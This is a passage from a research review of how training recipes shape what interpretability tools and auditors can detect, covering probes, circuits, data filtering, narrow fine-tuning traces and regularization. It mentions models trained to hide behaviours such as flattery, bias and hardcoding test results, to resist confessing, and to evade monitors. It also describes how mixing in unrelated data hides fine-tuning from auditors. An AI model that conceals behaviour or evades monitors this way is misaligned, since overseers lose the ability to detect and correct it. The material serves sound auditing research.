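All of these comparisons mix the effect of the training method with the effect of the order, because supervised training always comes first. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, and that may be the largest change whichever method is used for it. OLMo 3 also has a version, RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Applying the base model's frozen probes to RL-Zero would separate the two effects.

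Some probes evidently degrade even when the average change is small. In the reinforcement-learning run on code in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting only partly repaired the probe. The blog post *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group FAR.AI in which deception probes got much worse after ordinary reinforcement learning on code.

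### Scoring every connection

Zhang and colleagues scored the connections in the kind of graph that other circuit researchers use, but with each whole attention or feed-forward block as a node. Removing the connections one by one to see which ones matter would take far too long. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If an earlier block contributes $O$ to a later block's input $H$, then removing that contribution changes the loss $L$ by approximately

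$$-\,\nabla_H L \cdot O.$$

If $O = (1, 3)$ and the gradient is $(0.2, -0.1)$, the dot product is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so removing the connection would raise the loss by about 0.1. One forward and backward pass through the model gives every $O$ and every gradient.

The researchers compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. All four had already had supervised fine-tuning. For each pair of models, they chose mathematics problems that both versions solved in answers of similar length, and measured the loss on the opening part of each version's own answer. They then summarised the scores in three ways:

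- **Activation intensity** is the average size of a score, ignoring its sign.
- **Information complexity** is the entropy of the scores' distribution, which is low when nearly all scores are alike and higher when they vary.
- **Distribution kurtosis** measures how far a few extreme scores dominate the rest.

A more diffuse circuit has higher intensity, higher entropy and lower kurtosis. In a made-up case where 1% of connections have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the intensity is 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 and the kurtosis is 95. If the share with a score of 1 rises to 10%, the intensity rises to 0.10 and the entropy to 0.33, while the kurtosis falls to 5.

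These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an opening one tenth as long as the average answer:

| Model | Further training | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 14.3 → 15.0 | 0.150 → 0.230 | 457 → 279 |
| Mistral | PPO | 5.9 → 6.6 | 0.084 → 0.149 | 421 → 307 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | GRPO | 6.7 → 7.7 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 766 → 560 |
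| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 11.3 → 11.3 | 0.164 → 0.180 | 522 → 453 |

In the three models trained by reinforcement learning, every measure moved towards a more diffuse circuit. There were exceptions on other datasets and with very short openings, but fewer as the openings got longer. The connection scores also varied more from problem to problem after reinforcement learning, so a circuit that an auditor traces on one problem may describe less accurately how the model handles another.

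DPO did not produce the same pattern. Intensity hardly changed, and on harder college-level problems entropy fell for all but the shortest openings. Kurtosis fell in every DPO comparison, but by 9% to 18%, compared with 17% to 42% for DeepSeek-Math under GRPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, because a model that keeps generating its own attempts encounters many routes to an answer, while a model trained with DPO learns from a mostly fixed set of preference pairs.

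Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at two sampling temperatures. At 0.6, the circuits became more diffuse and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2%. At 1.0, where the attempts varied more, the circuits changed less and accuracy reached only about 36.5%. They conclude that the spread of activity helps cause the improvement. But temperature affected how well training worked overall, so the changes in circuits and accuracy could both be results of successful learning. Also, if varied attempts spread a circuit, the higher temperature should have spread it more. The researchers respond that those attempts were too noisy to learn from.

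### How far the circuits spread

The kurtosis figures are the best evidence for diffusion because multiplying every score by the same number leaves kurtosis unchanged. Intensity, by contrast, rises whenever the gradients become larger, even if the model uses the same connections. If all active connections had equal scores, a kurtosis of 457 would mean that 0.22% of connections were active, and 279 would mean 0.35%. By this estimate, the share of connections in DeepSeek-Math's circuit grew by more than half but remained tiny.

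The study has no model that received more supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, so extra training of any kind might lower kurtosis, as DPO did. Each version's scores also came from its own answers, so a change in writing style could alter the scores even if training created no new route through the network.

Zhang and colleagues also did not measure circuit size at a fixed level of faithfulness. Their graph is coarser than those in most circuit research, which separate individual attention heads. A more even distribution of scores suggests that a faithful circuit would need more connections, but someone would have to extract circuits before and after training to confirm it.

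### Stable features, different routes

The two sets of findings are compatible because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose two blocks contribute 4 and 0 to a feature before training, and 2 and 2 afterwards. The feature's value is still 4, so a probe or dictionary that reads the sum gives the same result. But the number of active connections has doubled, and an auditor who removed the first block would now find half the effect.

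Shi and colleagues examined the middle layer, while Du and colleagues found the largest changes near the output. Shi and colleagues also started from base models, while Zhang and colleagues started from models that had already had supervised training. Taking both measurements on a single training run would show whether features stay in place while the number of routes between them grows.

If that is what happens, probes and dictionaries from just before the reinforcement-learning stage have a good chance of still working, though the threshold would need checking. A circuit diagram from the same checkpoint is more likely to leave out routes that the model uses after reinforcement learning.

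### From small open recipes to frontier models

All of this evidence comes from small models, and much of it from short training runs. Shi and colleagues trained for one pass through their problems, about 370 batches of 128. Companies that build the most capable models can train for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including ones that require long sequences of actions.

Some evidence suggests that longer training has different effects. When Du and colleagues continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy regardless of answer format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model was no longer learning only how to present its answers. Of the three reinforcement-learning pairs in Zhang's study, the distilled Qwen model improved most on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, rising from 46.7% to 70.0%. With openings one tenth as long as the average answer, it also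 had the largest rise in intensity on all three datasets. Three pairs that differ in so many ways can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that the changes stay small as training continues.

The small recipes show that a large gain on a benchmark needs little change in a model's features, but an auditor can't use them to infer how much a frontier model's features changed. The developer could measure that by saving checkpoints during the run and applying the same tests.

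### The readability of written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and auditors read it for clues about how the model reached its conclusion. This is useful only if a reader can follow the text and the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Supervised training on another model's solutions teaches a model to write like the other one. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a clear solution and a cryptic one that reach the same answer, so the working can become more or less readable without affecting the reward.

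Du and colleagues provide some evidence of the direction of change, at least for a small model doing mathematics. Features for operators and step boundaries grew, while those for connecting text and for the people, objects and units in a problem shrank. When Du and colleagues added the growing features to the model as it was before this training, it wrote more operators and a smaller proportion of content words. A sentence such as "She sells 3 of her 16 eggs, so 13 are left" might become "16 − 3 = 13". The clearer steps and delimiters would help a program find the answer, but a person would have to work out what the numbers refer to.

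Word counts are only a rough guide to readability, since a terse solution can be easy to follow. Even a fluent solution can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A better test would show readers the reasoning from successive checkpoints of one run and measure how often they find a planted error or correctly predict the model's answer to a changed version of the problem. This would measure the side effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, as distinct from the effects of deliberately rewarding a model for getting past a monitor, which can teach it to evade that monitor.

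## Training data: which concepts become easy to read

The mixture of text in pretraining also affects how easily an auditor can read a given concept in a model. Developers choose that mixture for capability and safety, and they often remove toxic or dangerous text. If models represent rare concepts less clearly, this filtering could make it harder for an auditor to detect the subjects the developer was worried about.

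### Why rare concepts share directions

Under superposition, rare features tend to share directions, so a probe for one also responds to its neighbours. Li and colleagues measure this by a feature's entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where every direction $v$ has length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 0. Each feature in the pentagon described earlier scores 0.81, because the two arrows on its far side point almost the opposite way, and opposite directions interfere with a probe as much as similar ones do.

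Some entanglement is unavoidable when $N$ directions have to fit into fewer dimensions, $M$. The squared cosines between all pairs, counting each direction paired with itself, always add up to at least $N^2/M$. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, that is 144/4 = 36. The directions paired with themselves account for 12, which leaves at least 24 to spread over 132 ordered pairs, or 0.18 on average. At least one pair must therefore have an absolute cosine of √0.18, about 0.43. In general, the minimum is

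$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

One feature can avoid overlapping with the others by taking a whole dimension for itself, but the other 11 then have to fit into three dimensions, which raises their minimum overlap to 0.52.

Li and colleagues tested whether a feature's frequency in the training data affects how entangled it is. They trained tiny transformers with a four-dimensional residual stream on three cyclic patterns of four symbols, which gave 12 features, and varied how much of the data came from one pattern. When that pattern was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. Even the common features were far above 0.43, the minimum the geometry allows.

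### Toxic text and toxicity probes

The researchers then trained a real language model, Olmo-1B, on a constant amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts. The posts made up from 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points, and each version was trained twice. To measure how readable toxicity was, the researchers collected activations from every attention head on 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity, and trained one linear probe per head.

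Probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the clean one, by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More of its heads also had unusually accurate probes. But the interval reflects variation between heads within one training run, so it is little help in estimating how much the gain would vary between runs. The 25% model also trained on more text in total, 25.7 billion tokens against 20.1 billion, which could explain some of the gain.

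The effect on steering was much larger. Li and colleagues took the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their activations away from toxicity while the model generated text. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of that text from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

| 4chan in the data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
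| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. But weak steering made it less toxic on ToxiGen than strong steering made the clean model, and worsened its predictions of ordinary text much less. This is consistent with toxicity having a less entangled direction in the model trained on 4chan, since steering along a direction also disturbs any other features that share it. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in Olmo, though, because that would require knowing all its features.

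Adding toxic data improved steering only until it made up about 10% of the training data. Beyond that, steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. This limit may not apply to auditing. The researchers report probe accuracies only for 0% and 25% toxic data, and the model's ability to label toxic text when asked kept improving as they added more. The best share of toxic data for an auditor could therefore be higher than the best share for a developer who wants a polite model.

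### How many mentions a concept needs

Toxicity is a broad concept, and it is hard to count how often a dataset mentions it. Facts are easier to count. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. (They left one out of the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.)

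Suppose a model reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $o$ the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear map approximates them all:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

Each entry of $W$ is the rate at which one number in $o$ changes as one number in $s$ changes, averaged over eight examples of the relation. These averages underestimate the true rates, so the researchers multiply $W$ by a factor $\beta$, chosen separately for each relation.

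To test the map, they used it to edit the activation for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of edits that worked is the relation's *causality*. They also counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, 0.66 with how often the subject appeared, and 0.59 with how often the object appeared, so co-occurrence matters most. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subject-object pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times each in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The timing of these co-occurrences made little difference. Relations with enough of them already had a good linear map at the earliest checkpoint the researchers tested, after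 41 billion of about 2 trillion tokens.

Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size. Merullo and colleagues also measured frequencies without changing them, so common relations might be easier to approximate for some other reason. Li and colleagues did change the data, and the two studies support each other on this point.

One exception to the pattern matters for auditing because it shows that a model can evidently recall and use rare facts without representing them in a form that this linear tool captures well. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but causality for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average in the training data.

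An auditor could also use a model's internals to infer what is in its undisclosed training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on how well the linear maps worked in OLMo-7B, then used it to estimate how often various objects appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the probabilities of the model's answers. Some estimates were far off, such as about 975,000 mentions of the constellation Boötes when the true number was 2,817.

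### What filtering does to detection

Suppose the two terms in a dangerous fact co-occur 20,000 times in the raw data and a filter removes 97% of those passages. The remaining 600 would fall below all three thresholds, but they would still far exceed the 21 that were enough for OLMo-7B to learn about stars. If dangerous facts behave like the relations Merullo studied, a filter that misses a small share of passages could leave the knowledge in the model but make it harder to find.

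Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide the most direct test of readability in filtered models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole documents about medicine. A second left medical tokens visible but never trained the model to predict them, and a third replaced those tokens with a placeholder. At the largest size, the model trained with the third filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with the second filter listed "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as causes.

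These models could still recognise medical text. Linear probes that separated medical from non-medical tokens were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. After a short round of refusal training, the model with replaced tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model with dropped documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

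Filtering hurt probe performance more on finer distinctions. When Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology from infectious disease, the token-filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered one. They suggest that a filtered model recognises medicine as text it has not learned to predict, which would not help it tell one unfamiliar subject from another. They ran this test only on the 61-million-parameter models, so the gap might shrink with size, as it did for the broader distinction.

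If the explanation is right, a probe for a filtered subject may detect unfamiliar text rather than the subject itself, and it could raise false alarms on other subjects that are rare in the training data. It would also be little help in distinguishing between two filtered topics, such as vaccine research and work on making a virus more contagious.

The explanation would also account for the different result with toxicity. A model trained without toxic posts has still seen nearly all of their words in harmless contexts, so toxic text does not look unfamiliar. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. They suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not against a propensity such as writing toxic text, which requires no particular knowledge.

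O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. However, they could still use such information when it appeared in their prompt, for instance from a search tool. An auditor would most want a working probe in that situation, but the model has had little training on the subject. The researchers did not probe the models, but they released them for others to study and note that little is known about how such ignorance appears in a model's internals.

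### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

The data mixture also matters in fine-tuning, where auditors usually want to know what the training changed. Much of the evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known quirk. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. The others gave bad advice, kept a word secret, or had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

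The method does not require knowledge of the fine-tuning data. The researchers ran random web text through the model before and after fine-tuning. They took the difference between the two middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over 10,000 texts. They looked up which words the average difference corresponded to, and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. For example, a model trained on the false baking facts wrote about cakes when the difference was added.

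A language model acting as an auditor received these outputs and tried to work out what the fine-tuning was about. Another auditor could only question the two models.

| Auditor | Found the broad subject | Also found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

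The researchers believe that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes regardless of the text. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the trace with the base model's value and left the rest alone. For example, if the trace points along the first coordinate, and the activation is (0.2, 1.0) in the base model and (1.2, 1.5) in the fine-tuned one, the edited activation is (0.2, 1.5).

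This edit made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse at it, but replacing other directions in that model had a similar effect.

The method found much less after broad training, and it detected little or no trace of instruction tuning in chat models. Tools that work well on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore help an auditor much less with a commercial model trained on varied data.

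### Mixing in unrelated text

Adding general text to the training data is a standard way to keep a fine-tuned model from forgetting its other skills. Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested how this affects the trace by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents of false facts. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones reduced the trace considerably. With equal numbers, the auditor's average grade was too low to show that it could find even the broad subject. With twice as many ordinary documents as false ones, steering with the difference produced text hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than the model's normal answers were.

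Simple averaging would not remove a trace this quickly. Suppose the model could learn only one constant bias $d$ for all text, with an error of $(1-d)^2$ on the false documents and $d^2$ on the others. The best $d$ would equal the share of false documents, which is 0.91 when there are ten false documents for every ordinary one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the trace instead fell to the baseline at that ratio. Even a few ordinary documents may teach the model to represent the subject only when it is relevant to the text. Or the model may have learned less, since Llama also believed the false facts less firmly. The other two models kept more of the false beliefs, so for them the mixture mainly kept this tool from detecting the training.

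Other tools can still find some of what mixing hides. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in a general text, it subtracted the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, and recorded the tokens whose scores had risen most. Tokens recorded at many positions pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. A word like "cake" can be recorded even when it is still far too unlikely for the model to write.

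More of the tokens found by the output method were relevant than with activation differences, and an auditor given them scored higher. This held at every ratio from no ordinary text to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document. Mixing therefore weakened activation differences more than the output method. Someone using only activation differences might have concluded that the model itself had become unreadable. The output method instead requires access to the base model's scores as well as the new model's.

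The crosscoders described in the section on instruction tuning have trouble with narrow fine-tuning for another reason. They can use only a limited number of features per token. Because narrow fine-tuning changes little on most text, features that describe the change do little to improve the average reconstruction, and common features take the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, corrected this by reserving part of the dictionary for differences between the models. Their training objective adds the penalty

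$$\|\Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations, the matrices $W$ hold the feature directions for each model, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved features. To make the differences more visible, they also included text that each model had written in answer to the same kinds of ordinary prompt.

Across ten model organisms, the new crosscoder found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. By default, the new crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor seldom has, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference. Kassem and colleagues did not vary how much unrelated text was mixed in, so we don't know whether their method works better than activation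 differences under mixing.

### The same behaviour, taught in different ways

A developer can also teach the same behaviour with different kinds of data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess, either by fine-tuning it on answers that kept the behaviour hidden or by using KTO, a method that also penalises answers that reveal it. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, data and secrecy training.

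An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. Averaged over the sets of tools, it found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then on discreet answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO.

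Tools that read or change the model's internals helped in only one of the four groups. The table compares their average success rate with that of an agent that could only chat with the model.

| Behaviour learned from | Secrecy training | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet answers | 40.2% → 46.9% |
| Conversations | Discreet answers | About the same |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
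| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Some gains were much larger than these averages. One set of models expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In the easiest group, an agent that could only chat discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts, while one with a sparse autoencoder did so in 8, after features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. But an agent doesn't always use the evidence a tool finds. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected results, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming tests, but the agent still asked only general questions about code.

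The best tools overall had another model write many varied prompts and did not use the audited model's internals. The most successful one raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Part of the difference between training methods is therefore in how readily a model reveals its behaviour in text, rather than in how well an auditor can read its internals.

AuditBench supports Szablewski and colleagues' finding that the training method affects how easily an auditor can find a behaviour, and it does so in a much larger model. It is less informative about ordinary training, because part of the gap between the easiest and hardest groups comes from secrecy training, and few developers train a model to hide what it does. The choice between documents and conversations is more ordinary, but the two datasets also differed in how much unrelated text they contained. Half of the 6,000 training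 conversations were general ones, included to keep the model's behaviour normal on most inputs. In the experiments on false facts, mixing in unrelated text at the same one-to-one ratio was enough to make an auditor using activation differences fail, so the unrelated text may be part of the reason the models trained on conversations were harder to audit.

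## Regularization and sparsity: how the training recipe shapes features and circuits

Two developers can train the same network on the same data and get models that differ in how easy they are to interpret, because they constrain training differently. Most of these constraints, called regularization, are meant to stop a network from memorising its training examples, while others make training faster or more stable. Most of the evidence about how they affect interpretability comes from image classifiers and toy models.

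| Method | What it does during training |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | Multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so weights that contribute little shrink towards zero |
| Dropout | Sets a random share of neurons to zero for each example, so the network can't depend on any single one |
| Input noise | Adds random values to the input, for instance to every pixel |
| Batch normalisation | Subtracts each neuron's average over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation |
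| Sparsity penalty | Adds the absolute sizes of the activations to the loss, which pushes small ones to zero |

Weight decay and a sparsity penalty both favour small numbers, but only the sparsity penalty favours giving a concept its own neuron. If a concept's direction is (1, 0), it uses one neuron, and turning it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which uses two. The sum of squares, which weight decay keeps small, is 1 in both cases. The sum of absolute values, which the sparsity penalty keeps small, rises from 1 to 1.41. A probe can detect the concept equally well in either direction, but an auditor who labels individual neurons needs the one-neuron version.

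### Object detectors in an image classifier

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made one of the first systematic comparisons of training methods. They examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with regions people had labeled for about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels and stripes. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two sets of regions was more than 4% of the total area they covered. They scored a layer by the number of different concepts its units detected.

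Network Dissection compared several versions of a network trained to recognise scenes. Three versions that differed only in their random starting weights had similar interpretability scores and an accuracy of about 50.0%. Without dropout, accuracy was 49.2%, and the network had more units that detected textures but fewer that detected objects. Batch normalisation raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of units that detected a recognisable concept, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the least interpretable version.

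Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's activations, so that concepts no longer line up with units. They had already shown that a random rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, although a matching change to the next layer would leave every prediction the same. They did not check whether batch normalisation causes such a rotation.

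If a training choice rotates features relative to the neurons, it makes neurons harder to label but doesn't make the model harder to probe, since a refit probe corrects for rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, likewise distinguish superposition from neurons responding to several concepts. A neuron can respond to two concepts simply because their directions are not aligned with the neurons, even if the directions are perpendicular and do not interfere.

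### Clearer neurons, but not in every network

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) replaced the human labels with a second image model, which turned each of the 50 images that most strongly activated a neuron into a vector. A neuron's *clarity* is the average cosine similarity between its vectors. To measure its *polysemanticity*, they split the images into two clusters and calculated how much the clusters differed. *Redundancy* is how similar each neuron's images are, on average, to those of its closest match in the same layer. In user studies, the computed measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74.

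The researchers then trained two families of image classifier, ResNet and VGG, on a small subset of ImageNet photos. They tried 40% dropout and, separately, a sparsity penalty on the second-to-last layer's activations. The scores are percentages.

| Network | Clarity, with dropout | Clarity, with sparsity penalty | Redundancy, with dropout | Redundancy, with sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
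| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 44.0 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 84.3 → 83.4 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.1 → 47.9 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 88.9 → 89.6 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 47.1 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 81.6 → 85.1 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 → 39.6 | 35.6 → 48.0 | 79.1 → 81.6 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Dropout made VGG's neurons clearer but also more redundant, and had little effect on the ResNets. The extra redundancy makes sense because a network that loses random neurons during training does better if others can take over. But these backups make it harder for an auditor to learn what a neuron does by removing it.

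The sparsity penalty raised clarity and lowered polysemanticity in all four networks. Polysemanticity fell from 91.5 to 67.0 in ResNet34 but only from 83.3 to 83.2 in the plain VGG-13. Dreyer and colleagues don't list the networks' accuracy alongside these scores, so it isn't clear whether the penalty reduced it.

Their results also support the older finding about batch normalisation, since VGG-13 had lower clarity with it than without it in all but one matching comparison. But ResNets use batch normalisation as standard and still had clearer neurons than either version of VGG when trained without dropout or the sparsity penalty. The effect of batch normalisation may therefore depend on the rest of the architecture.

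Randomly altering the training images, such as by cropping and flipping them, had no consistent effect on clarity. It raised the plain VGG-13's clarity from 34.3 to 41.8 but left ResNet34's almost unchanged. Training for longer also gave mixed results. Between about 40 and 400 passes through the data, ResNet34's clarity fell from 45.7 to 43.3, while the plain VGG-13's barely changed. But among published networks trained on all of ImageNet, the version of ResNet50 with more extensive training had higher clarity. The researchers suggest that long training may lead to memorisation on a small dataset but to more general concepts on a large one.

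### Simpler components or fewer of them

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined regularization in a network whose weights an auditor can read directly. A bilinear layer multiplies the results of two linear maps instead of passing one of them through a function such as ReLU. Its output for a particular class, such as the digit 5, is then

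$$x^T Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the input to the layer and $Q$ is a matrix calculated from the weights. Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the layer looks for, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly that pattern counts for or against the class. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, these patterns can be displayed as pictures.

Without regularization, the main patterns concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of memorization. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits. Dropout had little effect, even when it removed more than half of the neurons.

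To measure how concentrated a list of numbers is, Pearce and colleagues used

$$\frac{(\sum_i |a_i|)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

This measure gives 4 for four equal numbers and 1 for one number and three zeros. For 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it gives about 1.6, so small values count for little. The researchers applied it to the pixels in each pattern, and to the $\lambda$ values to estimate how many patterns matter.

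Input noise reduced the number of pixels in each pattern but increased the number of patterns. Weight decay reduced the number of patterns without simplifying them. (The paper's main text says that noise lowers the number of patterns, but the measurements in its appendix show an increase.) Weight decay would be more useful to an auditor who has to check every pattern, and noise to one who wants to understand the main patterns.

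These networks had a single bilinear layer and classified small images, so the results may not apply to a language model. Pearce and colleagues also trained small language models with bilinear layers, but used a weight decay of 0.1 in all of them. A six-layer model with bilinear layers, trained on children's stories, matched the loss of a standard design for the same training time and had slightly higher loss for the same amount of data.

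### How concepts can share a neuron when there is room for each

According to the capacity explanation, which Scherlis and colleagues quantified, concepts share dimensions because the network has too few to give each concept its own. The research report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes how concepts can end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when the network has more neurons than concepts.

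Its toy network has $n$ features and $m$ neurons, with $m$ at least as large as $n$. Exactly one feature is active in each input, and the network has to reproduce the input under a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$. At the start, every feature $i$ has a small random weight $W_{ik}$ on every neuron $k$. Leaving aside interference from other features, each weight's size changes at a rate proportional to

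$$(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda.$$

The first term is larger for larger weights, while the second is the same for every weight. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the squared length of the feature's weight vector is 0.9. A weight of 0.15 then grows at a rate of 0.005, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. The threshold between growing and shrinking is 0.1, and it rises as the vector's length approaches 1. Eventually only one weight remains, usually the one that was largest at the start, so a single neuron represents the feature.

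Two features have a 1 in $m$ chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, they can share it without error. Suppose feature A has a weight of +1 and feature B a weight of −1. When A is active, the neuron's value is 1, so the network computes 1 for A and −1 for B. The ReLU at the output turns the −1 into 0, the correct value for B, so both features stay on the neuron.

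There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and half of the collisions involve opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. The researchers' experiments across this range followed the formula closely. Lecomte et al. report in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can also cause this kind of sharing.

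The two explanations call for different remedies. If neurons are shared for lack of room, 256 neurons are enough for 256 features, but if they are shared by chance, it would take more than 16,000 to bring the expected number of shared neurons below one. In that case, a change in training might separate the features without a larger network. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests, but does not test, duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and training further, so that each copy might specialise in one feature.

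The sparsity penalty assigns each feature in the toy network to one neuron, but it doesn't stop other features from using the same neuron. Without the penalty, every neuron would carry a little of every feature. The shared neurons are therefore consistent with the result in Dreyer's image networks, where a sparsity penalty made neurons clearer.

The result depends heavily on the features never appearing together. If A and B were both active, their contributions to the neuron would cancel, and the network would miss both. One reader of the report predicted that features would share neurons much less, perhaps not at all, if they appeared together often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together. They also acknowledged that developers seldom use this kind of penalty and that other parts of a network, such as its activation functions, may matter more in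 practice.

Widening a real network partly tests the capacity explanation. When Bau and colleagues tripled the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768, detectors appeared for many more concepts, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Limited capacity was therefore probably part of the problem. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added detectors for few further concepts. Chance sharing might explain this, or the task might not require more concepts.

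### Training a transformer with most weights at zero

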